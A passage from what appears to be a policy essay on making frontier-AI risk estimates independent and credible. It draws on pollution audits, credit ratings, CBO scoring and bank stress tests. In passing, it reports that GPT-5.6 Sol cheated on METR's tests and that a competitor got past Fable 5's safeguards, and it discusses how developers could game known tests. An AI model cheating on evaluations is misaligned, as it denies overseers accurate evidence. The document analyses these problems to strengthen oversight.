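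The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the regulator was most likely to punish these plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator acted on them.

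The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the comparison is between years, not between randomly chosen groups.

An example with invented figures shows why the parts may work best together. Suppose a contract earns an auditor $2 million in profit, and a lenient report raises its chance of being rehired from 50% to 90%. Leniency is worth $800,000 in expected profit. If re-checks catch one false report in five, honesty is more profitable only if the penalty for being caught exceeds $4 million. Assigning auditors at random removes the reward for leniency, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the plant offers a bribe.

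### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

Certification and the threat of losing it did little while plants chose and paid their auditors, and this is the finding that carries over most directly to frontier AI. The conflict of interest isn't specific to pollution. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

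Pollution re-checks carry over only partly to AI. Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure ten days later. A second team could also repeat a test of an AI model, using the same checkpoint and rules fixed in advance, or verify that a safeguard is switched on. But nobody can measure a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, so an estimator couldn't be paid for getting that figure right. At most, a second estimator could work from the same evidence and show how far the two judgements differ.

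Each frontier AI developer also has much more power over its evaluators than any factory in Gujarat had over its auditors, because there are far fewer developers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts roughly five. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants, so a full team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its business. An AI evaluator with three developers as clients would lose a third of its business if one left.

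Economists sometimes argue that concentrated markets produce better audits, because a large audit firm has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in such markets, but point out that even very concentrated US markets have failed to ensure reliable reporting without supervision.

Random assignment could still work with five developers and five evaluators, but evaluators would need months to learn each company's systems, and randomly reassigning them every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex settings such as financial accounts. A three-year term that the developer can't shorten or extend would preserve most of the benefit of random assignment, because the evaluator would have nothing to gain from pleasing the developer.

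Longer terms, however, make it easier for evaluators to become friends with the people whose work they check. The auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas embedded evaluators may share an office with the developer's staff for months. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that staff become "almost your friends", and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The Gujarat trial shows that better incentives can change the reports of auditors who have few ties to their clients, but it is weaker evidence about evaluators who have come to like theirs.

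### Credit ratings and budget forecasts

Credit ratings are closer to risk estimates than pollution readings are, because a rating is a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. The safest slice got the top rating, AAA. The bank that issued a CDO paid for its rating, and could sell more of the CDO at a high price if the AAA slice was larger.

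Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported. Their working paper put the average excess at 12.1%. The CDOs that received the largest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades than the rest, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good information that the model lacked.

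This evidence is observational, so CDOs that got large adjustments may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) makes this explanation less likely by comparing two departments within one agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored the same kind of product afterwards, and the two had different financial incentives. CDOs that the ratings department had treated more favourably were more likely to be downgraded.

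Even when every agency is honest, published ratings will also tend to be too favourable if a bank asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes only the best one. A developer could do the same with risk estimates. Suppose the true expected damage from a release is $50 million, and each estimator's figure is unbiased with a standard deviation of $10 million. The table shows the average of the lowest figure.

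| Estimators consulted | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million |
| 2 | $44 million |
| 3 | $42 million |
| 5 | $38 million |

Researchers disagree about whether banks mostly shopped for ratings like this or agencies bent their standards to win business. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests shopping, since a second agency may have refused to give the same rating. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies raised their ratings beyond what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The studies use different samples and outcomes, so both problems may have existed.

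A public register that recorded every assessment a developer commissions, before the work begins, would expose developers who shop for a favorable evaluator. It would also have revealed whether any company withdrew from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. But it would do little about evaluators who relax their standards to compete, and giving developers more evaluators to choose from could make that problem worse.

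Governments have a similar conflict when they forecast their own budgets, because an optimistic forecast lets them spend more now. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with the outcomes. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in euro countries, which had promised to keep deficits under a fixed limit. In Chile, which avoided the bias, independent panels of experts rather than the finance ministry supply key assumptions such as the long-run price of copper.

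Frankel's result for the euro countries resembles the cluster of Gujarat pollution readings just below the limit. A limit gives people a reason to adjust the estimate instead of the thing it measures. If a law barred releases whose estimated risk exceeded 1% a year, developers would have a much stronger reason to care who made the estimate.

Many countries have since created fiscal councils, public bodies that make or check budget forecasts but don't set budgets. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that countries with such councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. They call this evidence tentative. A government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council, so its intentions may explain the better forecasts as much as the council does. A government that only wants to look honest could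 also create a weak council. Evidence on AI evaluation has the same problem, because the developers that invite evaluators in may be those with the least to hide.

### Pledges, contracts and donors in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could still remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would nonetheless be a political and commercial question. At the end of the month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which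 risks they investigate and what they can publish.

These promises mainly concern access and publication. A group of evaluators and researchers tried to fill in the rest with an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions cover all four parts of independence:

- **Selection:** developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
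- **Payment:** evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- **Access:** evaluators should see what senior risk staff see, and have funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.
- **Publication:** evaluators should have full editorial control, and developers should be able to redact only for a few specified reasons and within a limited time.

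The letter leaves the choice of evaluators to the developer and allows the developer to pay them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests these are serious omissions, though asking for several evaluators at once makes it harder to rely on one lenient firm. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, but also the heads of several organisations that would get the access and so have an interest in the proposal. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs one of these organisations, Transluce, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that prevent it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

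Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, does not appear to meet the condition on payment. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report could endanger business worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. A reader of a favourable report could not tell whether the partnership had influenced it, even though Accenture has a reputation to protect and its AI subsidiary, Faculty, may do excellent work.

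METR avoids this conflict by taking no payment from developers for its evaluations. It relies on donations, including money raised through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund, so its income doesn't fall when it criticises a developer. But it still depends on developers for access, and would have little to report without it. The arrangement is also hard to expand, because every additional assessor would need its own donors.

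### Evaluators who gain from alarm

Donors can create a bias too. People who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI presumably believe the risks are serious, and an organisation that kept finding them negligible might struggle to raise more money. Alarming findings also attract press coverage and create demand for further evaluations. A consultancy that sells safety services gains from finding problems it can offer to fix.

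Competitors have an even plainer motive. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, reports that officials acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told them about it. The flaw may have been serious, but a competitor is a poor judge of its severity.

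METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply exaggerate risk. It judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause the catastrophes METR examined, and it declined to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's longest time horizon, more than 270 hours, as a real measurement. Donors may still have subtler effects, such as influencing which dangers an organisation chooses to study. But they rarely have a say in whether an evaluator may publish or return for another evaluation, so their influence is probably weaker than a developer's.

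Exaggerating risk can also do harm. If an estimator reports twice the true expected damage from a release and the developer delays it, people lose whatever benefits it would have brought. An exaggerated warning that fails to come true also makes the next one easier to ignore. Gujarat's scheme paid auditors for agreement with a second measurement, which discouraged both exaggeration and leniency. The flat fee from a central fund also meant that an auditor could not demand extra money from a plant by threatening a bad report. AI evaluators could adopt both ideas for any result that a second team can reproduce.

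### Licensed verifiers, shared funds and a government estimator

Some lawmakers want the state to license private evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which establishes standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend, in a report due in November, whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to embed evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Standards and a registry can exclude incompetent evaluators, but they don't settle who chooses and pays the others.

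*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for competition between private certifiers authorised by the government. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and favours testing several approaches against one another. He includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win customers. These would have to be strong, because some rating agencies, which also competed for business from the companies they judged, loosened their assumptions to match a rival's.

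The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, was calling for a committee vote on it. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months.

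The bill handles access and publication well. Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request, and the verifier would send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could remove certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, from the public version, but officials could challenge excessive redactions. An evaluator with these rights would not have to rely on the company's willingness to grant access again.

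Much as in Gujarat before the trial, the developer would pick its verifier from a licensed list and pay it. The bill's verification rules don't cover when the developer may replace the verifier, and a later regulation would set the conflict-of-interest rules. For a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the bill itself forbids both results-based payment and any financial interest between auditor and developer. It isn't obvious that a joint business group like Accenture's would count as such an interest.

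The government could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, which resembles the re-checks in Gujarat. But an official would decide when to order them, instead of selecting cases at random, and the same verifier might carry them out. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Catastrophes are rare, so this rule would seldom punish lenient verifiers, and the exception gives cautious ones a reason to report every conceivable weakness. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another deterrent to approving a dangerous model but may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job.

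The bill's standard nearly requires an estimate. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. For instance, a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, which would be acceptable for a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits. A verifier applying this standard has to form some view of both the benefits and the risks, though the bill doesn't require it to publish numbers.

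Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed this idea. A fund ends direct payment by developers, but if they still choose the evaluator, lenient evaluators still get more work. Assigning evaluators at random would fix this at little extra cost. The table compares the proposals, assuming that a government estimator or a Gujarat-style lottery would have legal authority.

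| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Can the developer withdraw access? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluator | Developer | Developer or donors | Yes | Set by contract |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | No | Developer redacts; officials can review |
| Shared fund alone | Developer | The fund | Yes, unless a law prevents it | Set by contract |
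| Shared fund with random assignment | A lottery | The fund | No | Set by law |
| Government estimator | The law | Taxpayers | No | Government |

One government estimator could cover all five developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But CAISI's budget is $15 million. Sexton considers that too small to assess models systematically and wants at least $100 million a year. For comparison, Accenture plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on AI safety.

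Requiring assessments by law has a drawback, whoever makes them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only to satisfy a rule tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Both problems are plausible. The plants in Gujarat met a legal requirement by buying worthless reports, but the reports became useful after the reforms, under the same requirement.

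### Whether an estimate should be able to stop a release

Even a fully independent estimator can be overruled if the developer may release the system anyway. Two leading developers disagree about whether government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The blueprint would also put parts of several state measures, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and stop states from making their own rules. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that government should be able to block or reverse the release of systems that fail their tests, as the aviation regulator does with aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology describes both proposals and notes that OpenAI's requirement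 would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity allowed.

Sexton argues for a mandatory gate. Americans already expect the government to vet cars, medicines and nuclear plants before the public is exposed to them. He argues that the government already has a veto over AI releases, as the Fable 5 order showed, but uses it unpredictably. Officials later lifted the order's restrictions without saying what had changed. A legal process with published reasons would treat companies more equally. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can then suspend the model.

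His paper also gives the main arguments against a gate. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A gate controlled by the executive would also let a president punish a disfavoured company. A deadline could meet the first objection, but an overstretched agency would then let models through without examining them properly.

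A gate's value depends on how good the estimates are. Suppose, using invented figures, that one release in 50 would cause $10 billion in damage, and that a gate wrongly delays a tenth of the safe releases at a cost of $500 million each. If evaluators catch 60% of the dangerous releases, the gate prevents an average of $120 million in damage per release and costs $49 million. If they catch only 20%, it prevents $40 million, and society would be slightly better off without it. This calculation leaves out the chance that a gate makes developers more careful beforehand, as the threat of closure did with the dirtiest plants in Gujarat.

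A gate would also increase the pressure on whoever makes the estimate, as the euro area's deficit limits appear to have done for budget forecasters. One way to reduce this pressure is to separate estimating the risk from deciding whether to accept it, as countries with fiscal councils do with budgets. An estimator with guaranteed funding, access and publication rights could state the risk, and an elected government or a regulator could make the decision. A minister who allowed a release despite the published estimate would then have to explain why.

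## The benefits and costs of publishing the method

A published estimate restrains a minister or developer only if people have reason to believe it. One reason is the estimator's independence. Another is that critics can follow the published method and look for mistakes, which they can't do if they see only the result.

An estimator can publish six kinds of material, and each lets a critic check something different. The table uses the invented ransomware example, in which a new AI system raises expected damage from $20 million to $49.5 million a year.

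| Material | In the ransomware example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Attackers get full access to the AI system; defenders don't adapt | Whether the estimate fits the planned release |
| Data | Incident reports and each expert's answers | Whether someone else would draw the same figures from them |
| Code | The simulation | Whether the calculation matches its description, for instance in how it treats correlation |
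| Test items | The hacking tasks behind the benchmark score | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks and the scoring is right |
| Parameter values | 25 gangs, 6 attempts each, 15% success, $2.2 million per success | Which figure causes a disagreement, and how much it matters |
| Past errors | Forecasts for earlier releases beside recorded losses | How far to trust the stated range |

Publishing one kind of material rarely makes up for the lack of another. A critic who has the code but not the data can check the arithmetic but little else. A forecaster's record of past errors is the easiest evidence for non-specialists to use, because they can judge it without understanding the method, but such records exist only for events that happen fairly often.

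### The Congressional Budget Office

For about fifty years, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated how proposals before the US Congress would affect the budget. A 1974 law requires it to do this for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It publishes roughly 700 estimates in a typical year, according to *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024). Together with the congressional staff who estimate tax revenue, it also gives lawmakers thousands of private estimates for proposals they are still drafting.

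CBO (2025) explains the main conventions. An estimate is a single figure near the middle of the likely outcomes. It covers ten years and measures the difference from a baseline, which is CBO's projection of spending and revenue under current law. By long-standing practice, CBO also assumes that a bill won't change the overall size of the economy. CBO openly uses some rough conventions. Its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that when the government has formally proposed a regulation but not adopted it, the baseline typically includes half of the expected effect.

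Fixed conventions make bills comparable and leave analysts less room to favour one, but they can lead to misleading estimates. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, and his colleagues give the example of admitting more high-skilled immigrants. CBO holds the economy fixed, which leaves out a budget effect that is much larger than the one it counts and has the opposite sign. Because CBO publishes this convention, a reader can at least tell that the score omits something important.

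Lawmakers also draft bills to suit the scoring conventions. A tax cut that costs $100 billion a year scores as $1 trillion over ten years if it is permanent, but as $500 billion if it expires after five. If a later Congress extends it for another five years, the original score will have covered only half of the ten-year cost. Congress set the tax cuts of 2001 to expire at the end of 2010 and most of the individual tax cuts of 2017 to expire at the end of 2025, then extended most of both. Senate rules against raising long-term deficits gave the drafters another reason for these dates. In 2025 the Senate instead measured the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts against a baseline that assumed they would continue, which removed most of that cost from its official tally.

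The law already requires a baseline of this sort for spending. CBO must assume that most programmes costing more than $50 million a year will continue after they expire. Its January 2025 baseline included $1.8 trillion over ten years for expiring programmes, $1.1 trillion of it for food assistance. Extending food assistance appears to cost almost nothing against this baseline, while extending a tax cut usually appears at full cost. When a bill extends an expiring spending programme, CBO typically also gives the cost against current law.

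Keeping the conventions secret would not have stopped drafters from using expiry dates, because they can ask for private estimates of several versions of a bill and pick the cheapest without seeing any code. An AI estimator who lets a developer request repeated confidential assessments has the same problem. Publishing the conventions at least lets other people correct for the expiry dates, since anyone who knows about the ten-year window can work out what a permanent tax cut would cost.

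### CBO's errors and the demand for its code

CBO regularly compares its budget projections with what happened, and it has posted the data and code so that others can repeat the comparison. It also uses its past errors to draw ranges around some projections, such as those for the deficit, with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. Past errors are a much better basis for a range than an analyst's confidence.

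CBO seldom gives a range for the cost of a bill because, it says, calculating one would delay the estimate and data on the likelihood of different outcomes are scarce. Errors in these estimates are also harder to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened without the bill. In 2022, for example, CBO estimated that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of September 2024. A congressman later asked why the tax authority had collected only $1.3 billion. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain initiatives and that the authority had not tracked the total. CBO had already lowered its projections because hiring was slow, so the original estimate was probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

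Some lawmakers want CBO to publish far more. Representative Warren Davidson introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act in January 2025. According to the summary on congress.wiki, the bill would make CBO post the models, data-preparation code, inputs and assumptions behind its estimates. If the law forbids releasing some data, CBO would have to list the variables, give whatever summary statistics it can, cite the legal restriction and say how to contact people who have full access. The summary records no progress on the bill since its introduction.

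CBO already publishes some of its models, and this has helped other researchers. Representative Lloyd Smucker points out that the Yale Budget Lab used code from CBO's capital tax model to build an open-source model. But CBO has only about 270 staff, and analysts who prepare code for outsiders have less time to estimate bills. Many of its models also use confidential tax or health records. CBO warns that releasing some of these models would let people infer the confidential inputs from its published projections.

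In the ransomware example, if an estimator publishes the total of $49.5 million and every factor except the probability of success, anyone can recover the missing 15% by dividing the total by the product of the other three factors (25 × 6 × $2.2 million). To protect that figure, the estimator would have to withhold a second factor or publish only a rounded total.

Even with the complete code, outsiders could not reproduce every estimate. Elmendorf and his colleagues note that CBO insists its estimates are produced by analysts, not models. The analysts decide what a vague clause means and whether a model suits the bill. Someone producing an AI risk estimate similarly has to decide how a test score carries over to real companies, so a log of such decisions may be more useful to a critic than the code.

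### Why a regulator might hide its model

Publishing a method lets outsiders check it, but the people it assesses may use what they learn to pass without becoming safer. Economists have studied this problem in bank stress tests. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the results to help set how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the banks must hold.

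Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, compare the harm from revealing a regulator's stress-test model to banks with the harm from hiding it. Banks that know the model can buy assets whose risk it underestimates, but keeping it secret may lead them to avoid risky but worthwhile investments for fear of failing the test.

This example uses invented figures in the framework of an earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017). A bank can buy three risky portfolios and knows how good each one is. The regulator has only an imperfect model.

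| Portfolio | Value to society | Bank's profit | Chance that the regulator passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −$15m | $10m | 20% |
| Useful | $8m | $12m | 60% |
| Very useful | $12m | $14m | 90% |

If the regulator reveals its assessments first, the bank buys whatever will pass, including the harmful portfolio when the model's assessment of it is wrong. The expected value to society is then $12.6 million (0.2 × −15 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.9 × 12).

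If the regulator hides its assessments, the bank has to weigh the profit from passing against the cost of failing. If it fails, it must sell the portfolio and hold something safe. Suppose failing costs it $10 million. The useful portfolio is still worth trying, with an expected profit of $3.2 million (0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10), but the harmful one has an expected loss of $6 million. If failing costs $30 million, the bank gives up the useful portfolio too.

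| Bank's cost of failing | What it buys if the model is hidden | Value to society, hidden | Value to society, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | All three | $12.6m | $12.6m |
| $10m | Useful and very useful | $15.6m | $12.6m |
| $30m | Very useful only | $10.8m | $12.6m |

Secrecy therefore works best when banks fear failing enough to avoid bad investments, but not so much that they avoid good ones. In the first row, secrecy does no good because the bank hardly minds failing. If each failure also cost society $2 million, the hidden model's result in that row would drop to $10 million, and revealing the model would be better for both the least and the most fearful bank.

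The regulator could also keep the model hidden and make the test easier. If the useful portfolio had a 75% chance of passing, the most fearful bank would buy it again. But the easier test would also let through more harmful portfolios from banks that hardly mind failing. Leitner and Williams find that revealing the model is better when banks differ greatly and must all meet the same standard. In other cases, revealing only part of it may be best.

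The theory assumes that the regulator's model stays equally inaccurate whether or not anyone criticises it, so it leaves out the main benefit of publication for an estimator. Suppose criticism reduced the harmful portfolio's chance of passing from 20% to 5% and raised the useful one's from 60% to 80%. The value to society with a revealed model would then be about $16.5 million, more than secrecy achieved in any row of the table. How much critics would improve a model is an empirical question.

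### The Federal Reserve's change of policy

Until 2018, the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. From 2019 it published more about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams, cites the 2016 argument by Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the test captured poorly. Leitner and Williams add that publishing even the hypothetical portfolios could do harm if too many banks copied them, because those banks would all lose money at once.

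Banks complained that they could unexpectedly fail the Fed's stress tests despite their best efforts to prepare. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed. In October 2025, the Fed asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing recessions and the scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The documents it proposed to publish cover equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that reflected the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026).

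The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028, it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering the total.

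TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, fears the Fed will come to rely on a test that lacks credibility and can no longer show whether the largest banks have enough capital. Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. It also reports the banking associations' reply that public comment makes the test more accurate.

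It is too early to tell who is right, because banks have not yet been through a test that uses the revised models. It would help to see whether banks increase their holdings of assets for which the Fed's models predict smaller losses than other models do. That would be better evidence than smoother capital requirements, which averaging would produce even if the test were bad.

### Restricted figures and held-back test items

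A developer facing an AI risk estimate is in a similar position to the bank. It usually knows its system better than the estimator does, and it profits from a release even when society doesn't. If it knows exactly which tests feed into an estimate, it can improve only those results. But if it knows nothing about the method and a bad estimate can block a release, it may hold back a useful system or spend months on safeguards that the estimator ignores.

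Publication has two further drawbacks for AI systems. Published test items can end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed threat scenario can help attackers. A table of success rates for each step of a biological attack, with and without AI, would show attackers where they are most likely to fail and where AI would help them most.

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper supported tiered disclosure, in which everyone would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and parameter values. Participants thought that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. This seems right for ransomware, where the steps are common knowledge, but the structure may be the most dangerous part of a model that describes a new route to a biological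 weapon.

Restricting the numbers also prevents most critics from challenging them. One remedy would be to borrow the exception in the CBO Show Your Work Act. An estimator who withholds a figure could say what it measures, give a broad range, state the reason for withholding it and name the bodies that have checked it. The public would still have to trust those bodies, but it would know what had been withheld and why. Participants also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it, since they may otherwise keep quiet.

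For test items, the usual compromise is to publish a sample and keep the rest secret. Suppose an estimator publishes 50 of its 200 tasks, chosen at random. Outsiders can judge the quality of those 50, and the estimator can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model solves 80% of the public tasks but only 55% of the secret ones, it has probably trained on the public tasks or on something very similar. But a gap of less than about 15 points could be chance, so this comparison catches only serious contamination. Secret tasks also become less secret each time someone runs them on a developer's computers. An estimator could replace them regularly and publish the retired ones, so that critics could eventually check every task behind an old estimate.

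### Advance registration

Estimators can also cheat, or fool themselves, by choosing the method after seeing the results. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, METR published the time horizon under each of three counting rules, but a less open estimator could have published only the result that suited it.

Registering the method beforehand makes this kind of choice visible. The estimator records what it will measure, which attempts it will exclude, how it will combine the experts' answers and what result would change its conclusion. If publishing the plan would help the developer prepare, the estimator can instead deposit it with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. When the estimator releases the plan after the assessment, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Keeping the plan secret until the test is over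 deters gaming, but secrecy after that mostly protects the estimator from criticism.

A registered plan can turn out to be a poor one. For example, METR usually counts cheating as failure, which would be a poor rule for estimating cyber risk. An estimator should be free to depart from its plan if it also reports the result the plan would have given. Registration also can't fix a bad test. Some of OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-5.4 were still badly wrong.

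A developer or regulator could also register the highest acceptable risk before anyone estimates a particular system's risk, which would stop it from moving the limit to fit the result. Jackson and colleagues note that a process with limits fixed in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does.

### Registers of assumptions

A method that was reasonable when an estimator published it can become outdated without anyone changing a word. Workshop participants therefore recommended tracking the assumption behind each parameter, with the evidence for it and the estimator's confidence in it. If the register is public, outsiders can report that an assumption has failed. Three entries for the ransomware model might look like this:

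| Assumption | Evidence | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers can get past safeguards | Tests of current safeguards | A safeguard that outside testers repeatedly fail to defeat |
| Defenders gain less from AI than attackers in the first year | Expert judgement | Data showing that companies patch flaws much faster |
| AI adds about five gangs to the existing 20 | Experts' answers about a hypothetical system | Police or insurance records after a comparable release |

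Participants generally agreed that a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence should also prompt updates. The release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack would be a reason to review the estimates. For example, when AI matched top virologists years earlier than forecasters had expected, a register would have flagged every estimate that relied on the later date.

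Some of the best warning signs, such as how criminals use a model, are in usage logs that only its developer holds. A register that relies on public reports will therefore often be late, but it will still show readers how old the evidence is.

### Several models of the same risk

Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field should build several independent risk models and compare them instead of defending one published method. A result deserves more confidence when models with different assumptions agree on it, and when they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters most. Models that disagree about the size of a risk can still support the same decision. Suppose one model puts the uplift from a release at $30 million and another at $120 million, but in both, vetting customers would prevent more damage than filtering the system's answers. A developer could choose vetting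 without knowing which total was right.

Several models are also harder to game than one, because a change that exploits something one model misses may raise another model's estimate. The Fed will use this approach under its new rules, testing banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks each year and counting the larger loss. An AI regulator that wanted to be confident a release stayed below a limit could likewise use the highest estimate, though an average would be more suitable for comparing costs and benefits.

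Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI risk have almost no track record, so whoever combines them must choose the weights by judgement and should publish the separate results too. The models also have to be independent, because five models that rely on the same benchmark, or on the same AI system simulating the experts, could all be wrong for the same reason.

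Someone has to bring the results together. Participants considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a template, since it assesses many independently built models and reports an overall view. But its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and Jackson and colleagues say its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. Frontier AI developers would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

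### How much three AI estimates disclose

AI estimators currently differ widely in what they publish. The next table compares SaferAI's cyber models, METR's report on GPT-5 and OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4's deployment. OpenAI's simulation is a useful comparison because the company can see what happens after a release, although it is not an independent estimator of its own model.

| Material | SaferAI's cyber models | METR's GPT-5 report | OpenAI's deployment simulation |
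|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Stated, including full access for attackers and static defenders | Stated, but some depend on OpenAI's unpublished answers | Stated, including that users will behave much as before |
| Data | Experts' answers, at least in summary | Test results; longer extracts of the model's reasoning withheld | Rates of each behaviour; conversations withheld |
| Code or calculation | Formula and simulation described | Time-horizon calculation public; the step from there to "unlikely" is a judgement | Procedure described; outsiders can try it on public conversations |
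| Test items | Two public benchmarks | Some public, others held back | Private conversations |
| Parameter values | Published | No probability given | Predicted rates for 20 behaviours |
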